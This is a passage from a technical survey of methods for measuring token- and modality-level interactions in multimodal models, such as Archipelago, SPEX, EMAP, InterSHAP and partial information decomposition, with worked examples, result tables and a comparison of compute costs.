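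With the neutral baseline of 0, every single token and every pair has a Möbius coefficient of 0, and the triple has a coefficient of 1. With the baseline of −1, each pair has a coefficient of −4 and the triple has a coefficient of 8. A parity function therefore lacks pair effects only if the baseline is neutral.

Averaging over contexts doesn't solve the problem. With the neutral baseline, the Banzhaf index at $p=0.5$ gives each pair a score of 0.5, which looks like three ordinary pair interactions. With the other baseline, the pair difference is −4 when the third token is hidden and +4 when it is visible, so the average is 0. The coefficients in FIxLIP's surrogate would then all be zero, although each token can reverse the answer.

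### Grouping tokens before scoring them

The simplest remedy is to choose larger units first. One can join words into phrases and use a segmentation program to join patches into objects, then hide or show each unit as a whole. This makes the result less dependent on where the patch grid cuts an object, but the choice of units also decides which interactions can appear. For the parity example with the neutral baseline:

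| Units | Interactions between units |
|---|---|
| word, ball, bucket | no pairs, one triple of 1 |
| word, ball and bucket together | one pair of 1 |
| word and ball together, bucket | one pair of 1 |
| all three together | none |

If the segmentation program puts both objects in one segment, the results show a pair interaction that does not exist between any two tokens. Grouping can also hide interactions that cancel each other. If "red" has an interaction of +2 with the ball patch and −2 with a patch of the bucket, a segment that covers both patches shows no interaction with "red".

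*H-Sets* (Mehrotra, Clifford et al., 2026) tests how much segmentation matters for image classifiers. The method starts from an important pixel in each segment and adds pixels whose mixed second derivative with that pixel exceeds a threshold. If the set is too small, the strongest of these pixels becomes the next starting point. The paper compares segments from the Segment Anything Model (SAM), segments from the simpler Quickshift algorithm, and no segments. The scores below measure how much accuracy falls when the most important pixels are replaced, so higher is better. ImageNet contains everyday photographs and CUB contains birds.

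| Network and data | SAM | Quickshift | No segments |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet, ImageNet | 0.26 | 0.21 | 0.18 |
| DenseNet, ImageNet | 0.38 | 0.38 | 0.39 |
| DenseNet, CUB | 0.65 | 0.58 | 0.56 |
| MobileNet, CUB | 0.60 | 0.62 | 0.62 |

SAM's segments helped noticeably in four of the eight combinations of network and dataset and made little difference in the others. But the scores measure how important the chosen pixels are, and pixels can be important without interacting. The method scores a set by adding up absolute gradients over its random subsets, so a set can score high even if its pixels' effects only add together. The method also keeps only positive derivatives, which leaves out redundant pixels.

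### Owen values and hierarchical masking

Owen values, named after the game theorist Guillermo Owen, take groups into account but still give every token its own score. They average over random orders, as Shapley values do, but allow only orders in which the members of a group come one after another. In the three-token example, with "red" and "ball" as a phrase, this rules out the two orders in which the patch comes between the words. The remaining four orders give:

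| | "red" | "ball" | Patch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley value | 13/6 | 13/6 | 11/3 |
| Owen value | 2 | 2 | 4 |

The phrase and the patch now get 4 each, as if the phrase were a single token. Owen values avoid contexts that contain only part of a phrase, which may be unnatural inputs. But they are still first-order scores, so they don't show the interaction of 6 between the phrase and the patch.

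Hierarchical masking starts with large units and divides only those that matter. *SPEX* cites two such methods for language models, which score paragraphs first and then sentences or words, and notes that neither computes interactions. Hierarchical masking can miss joint effects at the first step. Suppose a question is about a ball that appears in both halves of a picture, and either copy is enough to answer it. Hiding either half alone doesn't change the answer, so the procedure would discard both halves, although hiding them together would change the answer.

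### Adding up pair scores

A pair matrix also gives a score for two groups if one adds up the entries that link them. This sum isn't the interaction between the groups. For the phrase "red ball" and the patch, masking the phrase as a unit gives 6, of which 2 belongs to all three tokens. Different pair scores give different sums:

| Pair score | Sum for the phrase and the patch |
|---|---|
| Möbius coefficient | 4 |
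| Shapley-Taylor index | 5⅓ |
| Shapley interaction index | 6 |
| Weighted Banzhaf index, $p=0.7$ | 6.8 |

The Möbius coefficients of the pairs leave out the three-token effect, while the interaction indices include a share of it in each pair. The Shapley interaction index gives half of the effect to each of the two cross-modal pairs, so their sum happens to count it exactly once. With two words and two patches, however, the index gives a third of any four-token effect to each of the four cross-modal pairs, so the sum counts that effect 4/3 times.

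In FIxLIP, Baniecki and colleagues search for the sets of tokens with the highest and lowest totals in their surrogate, and use these sets to evaluate and display the explanation. The totals contain only terms for single tokens and pairs. As with any score for two units, even a correct total can't show whether more than two tokens interacted, so a high total for ten tokens is not evidence of a ten-token interaction.

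### Merging pairs into groups

Archipelago, the method of Tsang and colleagues, finds groups without being given units in advance. It relies on the fact that if a set of tokens interacts, every pair inside it interacts in at least one context. The procedure has four steps:

1. Compute each pair's difference twice, once with all other tokens visible and once with all of them hidden.
2. Square the two differences and average them.
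3. Keep the highest-scoring pairs and merge those that share a token.
4. Score each group by the output with only that group visible, minus the output with everything hidden.

In the three-token example, "red" and the patch have differences of 2 and 4, so their score is (4 + 16)/2 = 10. "Ball" and the patch also score 10, and the two words score 5. Keeping the top two pairs merges all three tokens into one group with a score of 8. Squaring keeps the parity function's differences of −4 and +4 from cancelling out, giving a score of 16.

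Merging can produce a group that has no joint effect of its own. If we removed the triple's coefficient from the example, the same two pairs would still rank highest and merge. The size of a group also depends on how many pairs we keep. Tsang and colleagues kept three pairs for sentences and five for chest X-rays, which limited groups to four and six members, respectively.

Two contexts can also miss a group entirely. Suppose the ball covers four patches, and the model's score stays at 0 until two are visible and then rises by 1 for each further patch:

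| Visible patches | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 |

When the other two patches are hidden, a pair's difference is 0 − 0 − 0 + 0 = 0. When they are visible, it is 2 − 1 − 1 + 0 = 0. Archipelago therefore finds no interaction, although any three patches have a joint effect of 1. Tsang and colleagues exclude such cases by assuming that no group of more than three tokens has an effect that requires some of them to be visible and others hidden. They find this reasonable for sentences, because a blank has no meaning that could combine with a word. But a neural network can easily compute a threshold like the one above, and seems likely to do so for an object spread over several patches.

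Archipelago ranked the interacting pairs perfectly on four simulated functions with 40 inputs. On three of them, the other methods that could run did little better than chance. This is less impressive because Tsang and colleagues designed those three functions to have interactions that show up in Archipelago's two contexts. In a more useful test on BERT and the image classifier ResNet152, adding random contexts to the first two changed the list of top pairs only a little.

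For phrases in film reviews, Archipelago's group scores had a correlation of 0.84 with people's sentiment ratings, compared with 0.29 for the Shapley-Taylor index, using only the top and bottom 10% of each method's scores. But people rate a phrase by its total effect, which the group score also measures, while an interaction index subtracts the effects of the phrase's parts. The comparison therefore supports the group score as a summary of what a phrase contributes, but it can't show whether the detected groups are correct.

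### Recovering a few large interactions

SPEX looks for sets of any size directly, on the assumption that only a few of them matter. It describes the model by Fourier coefficients instead of Möbius coefficients. With $v(S)$ as the output when the tokens in $S$ are visible, the coefficient of a set $T$ is

$$F(T)=\frac{1}{2^n}\sum_S(-1)^{|S\cap T|}\,v(S).$$

This coefficient is half the difference between the average output when an even number of the tokens in $T$ are visible and the average when an odd number are. For "red" and the patch in the three-token example, the averages are 2.75 and 1.25, so the coefficient is 0.75. For all three tokens, it is −0.25.

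The Möbius coefficients follow from

$$m(S)=(-2)^{|S|}\sum_{T\supseteq S}F(T),$$

which gives 4 × (0.75 − 0.25) = 2 for "red" and the patch, as before. The factor in front explains why SPEX doesn't search for Möbius coefficients directly. For a set of five tokens, an error of 0.01 in a Fourier coefficient becomes an error of 0.32. According to *SPEX*, an earlier method by some of the same researchers that searched for Möbius coefficients failed in practice because of such noise.

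The search works like decoding a message:

1. A structured set of masks sorts all possible sets of tokens into 256 bins. Each bin yields one number, the sum of the coefficients in it. If only a few coefficients are large, most bins contain at most one.
2. Reversing which tokens are visible reveals the set behind a large coefficient. If one reverses "red" in every mask, the coefficient for "red" and the patch changes sign. If one reverses "ball", it stays the same.
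3. Reversing one token at a time would take as many rounds as there are tokens. SPEX uses an error-correcting code to choose combinations of tokens, which takes fewer rounds and tolerates some noise.
4. The method subtracts each coefficient it finds from the bins and looks again. It does all this with three different ways of sorting.

An input of 201 tokens takes about 31,500 model calls at this setting, compared with more than 1.3 million possible triples alone.

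*SPEX* tests the method on film reviews and on two sets of questions about text, HotpotQA and DROP. The table shows the share of variance in the model's output that each fitted function explains on 10,000 random masks. The last column gives this share for the best fit that includes every set of up to three units.

| Data and input length | SPEX | Single scores only | All sets up to triples |
|---|---|---|---|
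| Film reviews, 16–31 words | 0.97 | 0.75 | 0.98 |
| Film reviews, 1,024–2,047 words | 0.71 | 0.59 | too many sets |
| HotpotQA, 16–31 sentences | 0.67 | 0.49 | 0.72 |
| HotpotQA, 64–127 sentences | 0.63 | 0.53 | too many sets |

Interactions clearly add information. In the two rows where all sets up to triples could be listed, fitting all of them did slightly better than SPEX. But on HotpotQA inputs of 8–15 sentences, SPEX reached 0.87, compared with 0.77 for the fit with all triples. On the longer HotpotQA inputs, more than a third of the variance remains unexplained, so the assumption that a few interactions suffice is only roughly true. Random masks also hide about half of the input, so a good score on them is weak evidence that the fit describes how the model answered the complete input.

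When asked about a trolley rolling *away* from five people, GPT-4o mini gave the wrong answer 92.1% of the time. SPEX found a negative interaction among four words (both occurrences of "trolley", plus "pulling" and "lever"). These words also appear in the well-known version of the problem, which the model may have answered instead. In a HotpotQA example with 128 sentences, the strongest three-way interaction was among the three sentences that people had marked as necessary. *Not All Interpretation Methods Are Created Equal* (2026) questions this kind of comparison because the annotators listed the evidence without marking which items combine. It also notes that SPEX has been tested on only a handful of datasets.

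### Using trees to find the groups

ProxySPEX reduces the number of model calls to about a tenth by assuming that when many tokens interact, smaller subsets of them do too. Like ProxySHAP, it fits decision trees to the model's outputs for randomly masked inputs, but it then keeps the trees' largest Fourier coefficients. About 200 coefficients were enough in its tests on film reviews and image captions.

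A check on 20 samples from those two tasks supports this assumption. When one token at a time was removed from the sets with the largest coefficients, more than 80% of the resulting smaller sets also had coefficients among the largest. The smaller sets don't necessarily have effects of their own. With the neutral baseline, the parity example has only one nonzero Möbius coefficient, for the triple, but all eight of its Fourier coefficients have the same size, 1/8. Any effect that requires all members of a group to be visible looks hierarchical in this sense.

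The same example shows that whether a function has few interactions depends on the baseline. With hidden tokens at −1, the parity function has a single Fourier coefficient. This is ideal for SPEX but bad for ProxySPEX, because there are no smaller sets to guide the trees. *ProxySPEX* confirms this weakness with a simulated function that has ten interacting sets of five inputs and no smaller interactions. With the neutral baseline, the task is easier for the trees, but the number of Fourier coefficients doubles with each token that the effect requires. If a model needed ten patches together to recognise an object, this effect would have 1,024 coefficients of about 0.001 each, and SPEX could easily miss them.

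### Tests on multimodal models

Researchers have tested these methods mostly on text or images alone:

| Method | Models tested | Could the test find groups of words and patches? |
|---|---|---|
| Archipelago | BERT, image classifiers, an advertising model | No |
| H-Sets | Four types of convolutional image classifier | No |
| SPEX | Language models and LLaVA-NeXT | No, the question was never masked |
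| ProxySPEX | Language models and CLIP | Yes |

The test of SPEX on visual question answering used the dog and basketball example described earlier. It divided a single photograph into 48 cells and blurred the hidden ones, but did not hide any words in the question.

The CLIP test in *ProxySPEX* comes closest to what the "same side" question requires. For each of 50 captioned photographs, it masked 48 patches along with the words, a total of 60 to 85 tokens. The fitted function predicted CLIP's output better than single scores did, but the paper doesn't report how many of the interactions crossed modalities or had more than two members, so the improvement could come from pairs of patches.

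Work from 2026 hasn't closed this gap. Mehrotra and colleagues say that even adapting H-Sets to vision transformers is not straightforward. Baniecki and colleagues apply the Metagame to several multimodal models, but only for pairs. None of the studies in the table includes a third modality such as audio. SPEX and ProxySPEX treat the input as a plain list of units, so adding audio segments would only make the list longer. However, it is unknown whether a few interactions would still suffice.

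No search is necessary when someone already suspects a particular group. For the "same side" question, one can treat the word, the ball and the bucket as three units and run the model on all eight combinations of visible and hidden units, leaving the rest of the input unchanged. The Möbius formula then gives the triple's effect in that context. Repeating this with a neutral baseline and with the objects moved to the other side would show how much the result depends on how the units are hidden.

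## How much of a prediction depends on whole modalities acting together?

Before searching for interacting pairs or groups of tokens, one can check whether a model uses cross-modal interactions at all. A model can perform well without them by adding a score based on the text to one based on the image. For example, a tweet that says "best day ever" above a photograph of a birthday cake is probably positive, and either the text or the photograph is good evidence by itself. Knowing the architecture isn't enough to tell whether a model uses interactions, because a transformer that could combine text and image in more complex ways may have learned only to add their separate contributions.

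### Replacing a model with the closest sum

*Does my multimodal model learn cross-modal interactions?* (Hessel and Lee, 2020) proposed a test called empirical multimodally-additive function projection, or EMAP. The test replaces the model's scores with the closest ones that the sum of a text-only function and an image-only function could produce, then measures how much accuracy falls.

Take two questions and two photographs, with invented scores where a positive number means "yes":

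| | Photograph of a red ball | Photograph of a blue ball | Row mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Is the ball red?" | 6 | −2 | 2 |
| "Is the ball blue?" | −2 | 2 | 0 |
| Column mean | 2 | 0 | 1 |

The model answers all four combinations correctly. EMAP computes each new score as the row mean plus the column mean, minus the overall mean:

$$\hat f(t_i,v_j)=\frac1N\sum_k f(t_i,v_k)+\frac1N\sum_k f(t_k,v_j)-\frac1{N^2}\sum_{k,l}f(t_k,v_l).$$

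One equation in the paper has a plus sign before the last term, but the algorithm correctly subtracts it. The red question with the red ball gets 2 + 2 − 1 = 3, and the blue question with the blue ball gets 0 + 0 − 1 = −1. If the dataset consists of these two pairs, accuracy drops from 100% to 50%, because the second answer changes to "no". Hessel and Lee prove that no other sum has a lower squared error against the original scores over all combinations of texts and images.

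EMAP lowers the first score from 6 to 3. The difference of 3 is an average of the pair formula, with the question and the photograph as the two units and other items from the dataset as baselines. Three of the four baseline choices here give 0 and one gives 6 + 2 + 2 + 2 = 12, so the average is 3. Because the baselines come from the dataset, EMAP doesn't need a black image, but it does run the model on mismatched inputs, such as a question about a fridge with a photograph of a horse. DIME separates the modalities in the same way before it scores individual features.

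### What EMAP found in 2020

Hessel and Lee first tried EMAP on artificial data that required multiplying features of the two modalities. A neural network's accuracy fell from 99.0% to 53.8%, close to guessing. They then tested LXMERT on two question-answering datasets designed to require both modalities, and several models on seven tasks from social media. The table shows some of the results, with the best model for each task:

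| Task | Measure | Model | After EMAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| VQA2, questions about images | accuracy | 70.3 | 40.5 |
| GQA, questions about images | accuracy | 60.3 | 41.0 |
| Intent of Instagram posts | AUC | 91.3 | 91.1 |
| Popularity of Reddit posts | accuracy | 64.2 | 64.1 |
| Sentiment of tweets | accuracy | 80.9 | 80.7 |
| Relation between text and image in tweets | F1 | 53.4 | 51.0 |

AUC measures how well a model ranks positive examples above negative ones, and F1 combines the share of positive examples it finds with the share of its positive predictions that are correct. LXMERT clearly used cross-modal interactions to answer questions. On social media, only the last task's score dropped noticeably, and scores on the three tasks missing from the table changed by less than half a point.

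Comparing two models' scores doesn't show whether the better one gains from interactions between text and image. On tweet sentiment, a linear model, which can only add up the contributions of its features, reached 76.1%, and a more flexible model reached 80.9%. The flexible model kept 80.7% after EMAP, so nearly all of its advantage must come from something else, such as interactions within the text.

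A small drop shows that cross-modal interactions hardly improve a model's answers, but the model may still have them. Suppose a model scores 1 when text and image both contain a warning sign and 0 otherwise, and it raises an alarm above 0.5. The interaction between text and image is 1. If all four combinations are equally common, EMAP changes the scores to 0.75, 0.25, 0.25 and −0.25, but every decision stays the same.

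With one yes/no feature per modality, a sum can reproduce 14 of the 16 possible yes/no functions. The two exceptions are "same" and "different", as in the ball example. Sums fail much more often with more features. Hessel and Lee sampled over five million random logical functions with three features per modality, and a sum could reproduce none of them.

### Balanced modalities without interaction

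Parcalabescu and Frank (2022), in *MM-SHAP*, argue against using accuracy to measure how much a model uses a modality. If a model answers wrongly both with and without the image, its accuracy doesn't change, although it may have relied on the image and misread it. Accuracy also fails as a measure when the task is to judge whether a caption fits a photograph. If the caption describes a cat and the picture shows a dog, the correct answer is "no match", and a model will probably still give that answer after the picture is removed.

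MM-SHAP instead computes a Shapley value for every token and adds up the absolute values in each modality. The text's share is

$$\text{T-SHAP}=\frac{\sum_{j\in\text{text}}|\phi_j|}{\sum_{j\in\text{text}}|\phi_j|+\sum_{j\in\text{image}}|\phi_j|}.$$

For matching captions from MSCOCO, the text's share was 50.3% in CLIP, 35.5% in LXMERT and between 56.6% and 64.1% in four versions of ALBEF. Earlier studies had disagreed about whether such models rely more on text or on images, and these results suggest that the balance varies by model. The share can also stay nearly the same when accuracy changes. In a counting test, LXMERT had to choose between a correct caption and one with a wrong number. When the wrong numbers were small and common, its accuracy fell from 69.2% to 42.6%, while the text's share only moved from 47.3% to 46.4%.

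But a balanced share is not evidence of interaction. In the three-token example, the two words have Shapley values of 13/6 each and the patch has 11/3, so the text's share is 54%. The purely additive model with the same Shapley values has the same share.

An uneven share isn't evidence against interaction either. Shapley values split a joint effect equally among its tokens, so an effect that requires one word and three patches counts as 25% text and 75% image. The share depends on how many tokens each modality contributes to the effect. CLIP's balanced share doesn't show that it mixes the modalities deeply, because its encoders process text and images separately until the final comparison. Parcalabescu and Frank expected CLIP to be balanced because of this separation.

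### Interactions as a share of the output

InterSHAP, which Wenderoth, Hemker and colleagues (2025) introduced in *Measuring Cross-Modal Interactions in Multimodal Models*, gives interactions their own share. It treats each modality as one unit and runs the model with every combination of units visible. For each pair of modalities, it computes half the Shapley interaction index, $\phi_{ij}$, because the pair appears twice in a matrix. What remains of each modality's Shapley value goes on the diagonal:

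$$\phi_{ii}=\phi_i-\sum_{j\ne i}\phi_{ij}.$$

With $\Phi_{ij}$ as the absolute value of the average of $\phi_{ij}$ over the dataset, the score is

$$\text{InterSHAP}=\frac{\sum_{i\neq j}\Phi_{ij}}{\sum_{i,j}\Phi_{ij}}.$$

In the three-token example, the words as a unit and the patch each contribute 1 alone, and their interaction is 6. The matrix has 1 in each diagonal entry and 3 in each off-diagonal entry, so InterSHAP is 6/8 = 75%. InterSHAP is 0% for the additive model.

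When computed for a dataset, InterSHAP averages interactions over examples before taking absolute values, so opposite interactions cancel. For example, an interaction of +0.4 on half the examples and −0.4 on the rest averages to zero. A local version avoids this by computing the score for each example separately.

InterSHAP also depends on the output scale. Wenderoth and colleagues compute it on class probabilities. In the earlier example, where two inputs each add 2 to a logit of −3, InterSHAP would be about 35% for probabilities but 0% for logits.

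### Tests with known synergy

Wenderoth and colleagues built artificial datasets with 20,000 examples each, using the logical function XOR, which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. They trained a small fully connected network on each dataset, not a transformer. The results for two modalities were:

| Where the information is | InterSHAP | Loss of F1 after EMAP |
|---|---|---|
| In one modality only | 0.2% | 0 |
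| Only in the combination of both | 98.0% | 43.5 |
| The same in both | 38.6% | 1.8 |
| Nowhere, the data are random | 57.8% | 0.6 |

The first two rows are a good check on InterSHAP because the right answers are close to 0% and 100%. For the other two, nobody knows in advance how the network will combine its inputs. The random data show how InterSHAP differs from an accuracy test. No model can predict random labels better than chance, so removing interactions doesn't lower accuracy, but more than half of the network's behavior still came from interactions between modalities.

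On the data that required combining modalities, InterSHAP fell from 98.0% with two modalities to 88.8% with three and 64.1% with four. Wenderoth and colleagues offer two explanations. Their version of XOR is true only if exactly one input is true, so with three modalities, two true inputs are enough to show that the answer is false. The networks also learned the task less well, with F1 falling from 94.4 for two modalities to 79.2 for three and 76.4 for four. They can't rule out that InterSHAP itself contributes to the decline.

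The formula probably contributes. Suppose the output is 1 when all three modalities are visible and 0 otherwise, which is entirely a joint effect. The Shapley value of each modality is 1/3 and each $\phi_{ij}$ is 1/4, so each diagonal entry is 1/3 − 1/2 = −1/6. After taking absolute values, the interactions add up to 3/2 and the diagonal to 1/2, so InterSHAP is 75% instead of 100%. It is 67% for the same kind of effect among four modalities. A score for three modalities is therefore hard to compare with a score for two. The score also doesn't distinguish interactions between pairs of modalities from an interaction among all three.

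### Two medical datasets

Wenderoth and colleagues also applied InterSHAP to a dataset of 7,132 blood-forming cells, each described by its RNA and its proteins, where the task was to identify the cell type. InterSHAP was 1.9% when the network joined the two inputs at the start and 0.4% when it joined them just before the output. EMAP showed no change in performance. These InterSHAP values are averages, and the results differed between cell types. For the rarest type, with 97 cells, interactions accounted for 0.45 of a rise of about 0.52 in the predicted probability. For the other rare type, they accounted for only 0.12 of a rise of about 0.93, although the paper says that predictions for both types depend largely on interactions.

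The second dataset, MIMIC-III, has 36,212 intensive care records, with hourly measurements as one modality and fixed facts such as age as the other. For predicting a group of diagnoses, InterSHAP was 1.2% in a simple model and 6.8% in a more complex one. For predicting mortality, it was 11.0% and 12.3%, respectively. Nobody knows the right values, so these results show that the score can be computed on real data, but not that it is accurate.

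### Unique, redundant and synergistic information

Partial information decomposition (PID) measures information instead of effects on a score. Liang, Cheng and colleagues (2023), in *Quantifying & Modeling Multimodal Interactions*, applied it to large multimodal datasets. The basic quantity is mutual information, $I(X;Y)$, which is how much knowing $X$ reduces the uncertainty about $Y$, in bits. For two modalities $X_1$ and $X_2$ and a target $Y$, PID divides the total into four parts that can't be negative:

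$$I(X_1,X_2;Y)=R+U_1+U_2+S,$$
$$I(X_1;Y)=R+U_1,\qquad I(X_2;Y)=R+U_2.$$

$R$ is redundant information, which either modality provides on its own. $U_1$ and $U_2$ are the information unique to the first and second modality, and $S$ is synergy, the information that only the two modalities together provide.

Suppose a question is equally likely to be "Is the ball red?" or "Is the ball blue?", and the ball in the picture is equally likely to be red or blue. Neither the question nor the picture alone gives any information about the correct answer, but together they determine it, so the synergy is 1 bit and the other parts are 0.

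Most cases are less clear, because the three equations have four unknowns, so PID needs a separate definition of one part. Liang and colleagues define synergy by comparing the real data with all possible datasets in which each modality alone has the same relation to $Y$, but the modalities may be paired differently. Synergy is the total information in the real data minus the smallest total in any of these datasets.

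For a label that is true only when two independent coin flips both come up heads, this gives 0.31 bits of redundancy, 0.5 bits of synergy and no unique information. Because the flips are independent, "redundant" here doesn't mean that the inputs repeat each other. *Dependency, Compression, and Synergy* (2026), an overview, notes that the values depend on the chosen measure of redundancy.

Liang and colleagues compute the parts in two ways. One is exact but limited to inputs with about 100 possible values. The other trains neural networks to approximate them for images and text. Both gave the correct values for simple logical functions.

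### Information about the label or an effect on the output?

PID describes the data if the target $Y$ is the correct label, and a particular model on that dataset if $Y$ is the model's prediction. *Are Multimodal Benchmarks Really Useful?* (2026) describes the data, since it uses the answer to a benchmark question as the target. In the ball example, the label has 1 bit of synergy regardless of the model, but the predictions of a model that always follows the question and ignores the picture have none.

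Even when the target is the model's prediction, PID can attribute information to a modality that has no effect on that prediction. Suppose every question about red comes with a picture of a red ball and every question about blue with a picture of a blue one. A model answers "yes" to red questions and "no" to blue ones, without using the picture. The picture still predicts the model's answer perfectly, so PID measures 1 bit of redundancy, even though swapping the pictures wouldn't change the answers. PID also gives averages over a dataset, so it can't explain a single answer.

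PID estimates of a model's synergy can also differ from measurements based on effects on the output. In tests by Wenderoth and colleagues, the PID estimate was higher on random data (0.48) than on data that required both modalities (0.39), whereas InterSHAP was much higher on the data that required both.

### Newer vision-language models

Xiu, Luo and Nakayama (2026), in *A Comprehensive Information-Decomposition Analysis of Large Vision-Language Models*, applied PID to 26 open models with 0.5 to 90 billion parameters, including Qwen2.5-VL, InternVL3 and Gemma 3. The target was each model's own prediction on multiple-choice questions. To find out what a model would answer from one modality alone, they replaced the embeddings of the other with random noise of a similar average and spread.

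Redundancy and information unique to the image were small throughout. Synergy's share was high on MMBench, a test of general visual reasoning, and on POPE, which tests for hallucinations by asking whether objects are present in a picture. It was lower on the medical questions of PMC-VQA and on Reefknot, another hallucination test, where the models relied more on information unique to the text. Some model families consistently relied more on synergy, and others on language. *Towards Understanding Modality Interaction in Multimodal Language Models via Partial Information Decomposition* (2026) found a similar division among six benchmarks, using 20 models.

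Unlike the 2020 results, these suggest that much of what current models do on some benchmarks requires both modalities. The comparison is loose, because EMAP measures accuracy and PID measures information. Xiu and colleagues also average each modality's token embeddings, which may lose details such as an object's location.

As a check, Xiu and colleagues removed the image and related the loss of accuracy to the PID values. This can't confirm synergy by itself. *How Vision Becomes Language* (2026) writes out the relation

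$$I(X_V;Y\mid X_L)=U_V+S,$$

where $V$ is vision and $L$ is language. What the image adds once the text is known includes both its unique information and the synergy. *GeoPID* (2026) addresses this by comparing correctly matched images and texts with mismatched ones, and counts as synergy only what the correct match adds in a particular part of the model's representations.

### A model with separate experts

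*Feature-level Interaction Explanations in Multimodal Transformers*, whose pair scores came up earlier, builds the distinction into a model called FL-I²MoE. This is a mixture of experts, in which several networks each make a prediction $\hat y_i$ and another network sets their weights:

$$\hat y=\sum_i w_i\hat y_i.$$

With two modalities, FL-I²MoE has four experts, one for the information unique to each modality, one for synergy and one for redundancy. An extra training loss encourages each expert to take on its role. The experts and the loss come from an earlier model, I²MoE, which compressed each modality into a single vector. FL-I²MoE keeps a vector for every word piece and patch, so one can examine which tokens each expert uses.

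These vectors come from frozen pretrained encoders, which have already mixed information within each modality. The paper hides a token by setting its vector to zero, so hiding "piano" may still leave traces of it in the other vectors.

The researchers tested FL-I²MoE on three datasets. The task in MM-IMDb is to predict a film's genres from its poster and plot summary, and in MMHS150K it is to decide whether a tweet with an image is hate speech. In ENRICO, it is to identify the type of an app screen from a screenshot and a simplified drawing of its layout. Both ENRICO inputs are images, so it doesn't test interactions between words and patches. FL-I²MoE scored higher than I²MoE on MM-IMDb (F1 of 67.9 versus 60.3) and ENRICO (accuracy of 51.3% versus 45.4%). Part of the gain may come from better encoders, because the paper contradicts itself on whether both models use the same ones.

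In the main test of the pair scores, the researchers took the 10% most important tokens of each modality and formed all cross-modal pairs from them. They then hid either a random 5% of the pairs or the 5% with the highest scores:

| Dataset | Nothing hidden | Synergy expert: random / highest | Redundancy expert: random / highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| MM-IMDb (F1) | 67.9 | 57.0 / 56.0 | 61.4 / 59.3 |
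| ENRICO (accuracy) | 54.8 | 51.4 / 48.0 | 52.4 / 51.7 |
| MMHS150K (accuracy) | 70.0 | 68.0 / 67.1 | 68.4 / 67.5 |

Hiding the highest-scoring pairs always did more damage, but the margin was 2 points or less in five of the six comparisons, up to rounding. The test used one trained model per dataset. The paper argues that the margin must come from interactions, since all the tokens were already among the most important. That doesn't follow, because tokens within the top 10% still differ in importance, and in another of the paper's experiments, more important tokens also had higher pair scores. Hiding the highest-scoring pairs may therefore do more damage because their tokens matter more individually.

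### Do built-in explanations apply to other models?

The experts in FL-I²MoE provide evidence only about how FL-I²MoE works. An ordinary transformer trained on the same data may reach the same answers differently, even with the same encoders. In the paper's example, the film *Four Minutes*, about a pianist in prison, the ordinary transformer's importance map mostly covers a face and upper body on the poster, while FL-I²MoE's experts give more weight to the piano. If both maps are accurate, the two models used different evidence, and an explanation of one would be wrong for the other.

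The extra loss may also create a division that an ordinary model doesn't have, because it trains the experts to separate the types of evidence. A transformer trained only to predict the label can use the same layers for all types.

FL-I²MoE's experts are named for what they were trained to capture, but interactions can also come from how their outputs are weighted. Suppose the text expert always gives "music" a score of 5, but the weighting network gives that expert a weight of 0.8 when the poster is visible and 0.2 when it is hidden. The expert then contributes 4 with the poster and 1 without it. This creates a cross-modal interaction in the final prediction without involving the synergy expert, so the experts' separate maps could miss it.

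A model with a synergy expert can provide evidence about the data. If it predicts new examples clearly better than the best sum of a text model and an image model, then combining the modalities helps with that task. This doesn't show that an existing model combines them, but one can check by applying EMAP or InterSHAP to that model. The pair scores don't depend on the experts, so one could also compute them for the ordinary transformer and see whether the same words and patches score highest.

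## How much computation do these methods need?

Scoring whole modalities is cheap for a single example, because an image and a question have only four combinations of visible and hidden. (EMAP costs more, since it runs the model on every combination of text and image in the dataset, or a million runs for 1,000 examples.) For tokens, the cost depends mainly on how many scores one wants:

| Scores | 30 text tokens and 196 patches | 1,000 tokens |
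|---|---|---|
| Single tokens | 226 | 1,000 |
| Cross-modal pairs | 5,880 | at most 250,000 |
| All pairs | 25,425 | 499,500 |
| All triples | 1,898,400 | 166,167,000 |

Storing the half a million pair scores for 1,000 tokens takes only about 2 MB, but measuring them takes many model runs. Archipelago measures each pair in just two contexts, which still takes 51,304 runs for 226 tokens and about a million for 1,000 tokens. A regression uses each run to estimate all the pair scores at once, but for 226 tokens it has 25,652 unknowns (the pair scores, the single-token scores and a constant) and needs at least that many runs to determine them. Sparse recovery can use fewer runs than there are possible sets of tokens because it assumes that most coefficients are close to zero.

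### Passes, memory and access

A forward pass is one run of the model from input to output. A backward pass computes the gradients of one output and usually takes about twice as long.

| Method | Forward passes | Backward passes | Main use of memory | Access |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw attention, rollout | 1 | none | attention maps | attention maps |
| Composite methods | 1 | 1 per explained output | attention maps and their gradients | attention maps, gradients |
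| Integrated Hessians | about 50 to 300 | per forward pass, 1 ordinary and 1 second-order pass per token | intermediate results for second derivatives | second derivatives |
| Integrated Jacobians (dual encoders) | 50 per encoder | per forward pass, 1 for each entry of the output vector | gradients of both encoders | gradients, two separate encoders |
| MultiSHAP | about 47,000 for 49 patches and 10 words | none | little beyond the model | numerical score, masking |
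| FIxLIP | 131,072 full runs, or a few thousand encoder runs | none | regression | numerical score, masking, and the encoders' vectors for the faster version |
| Metagame, exact | $2^k$ for $k$ words to hide | $2^k$ if the underlying method uses gradients | same as the underlying method, per mask | same as the underlying method, plus masking |
| SPEX | about 31,500 for 201 tokens | none | outputs for all masks | numerical score, masking |
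| ProxySPEX | about a tenth of SPEX | none | outputs and decision trees | numerical score, masking |

Computing attention maps takes a single pass but can use a lot of memory. LLaVA-1.5-7B has 1,024 heads, so an input of 1,000 tokens produces about a billion attention weights, or 2 GB at two bytes each. Composite methods also need a gradient for each weight, which doubles the memory. Fast implementations of attention save memory by never storing the full maps, so these methods often require switching to a slower implementation.

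For comparison, Baniecki and colleagues say that first-order methods for CLIP take about one second per example, though this may cover only the image.

MultiSHAP is slow because it computes the differences for each pair separately. With 49 patches, Wang and Wang measured 17.5 seconds per example for 32 sampled contexts, 37.2 seconds for 68 and 70.0 seconds for 128, on a laptop with an Apple M2 Max chip. A model with 196 patches would have four times as many pairs, and each run would take longer. Each time the printed algorithm pairs a patch with another word, it reruns the model with that patch added to the context, although the result is the same. Storing these results would cut the 47,000 runs in the table to about 20,000.

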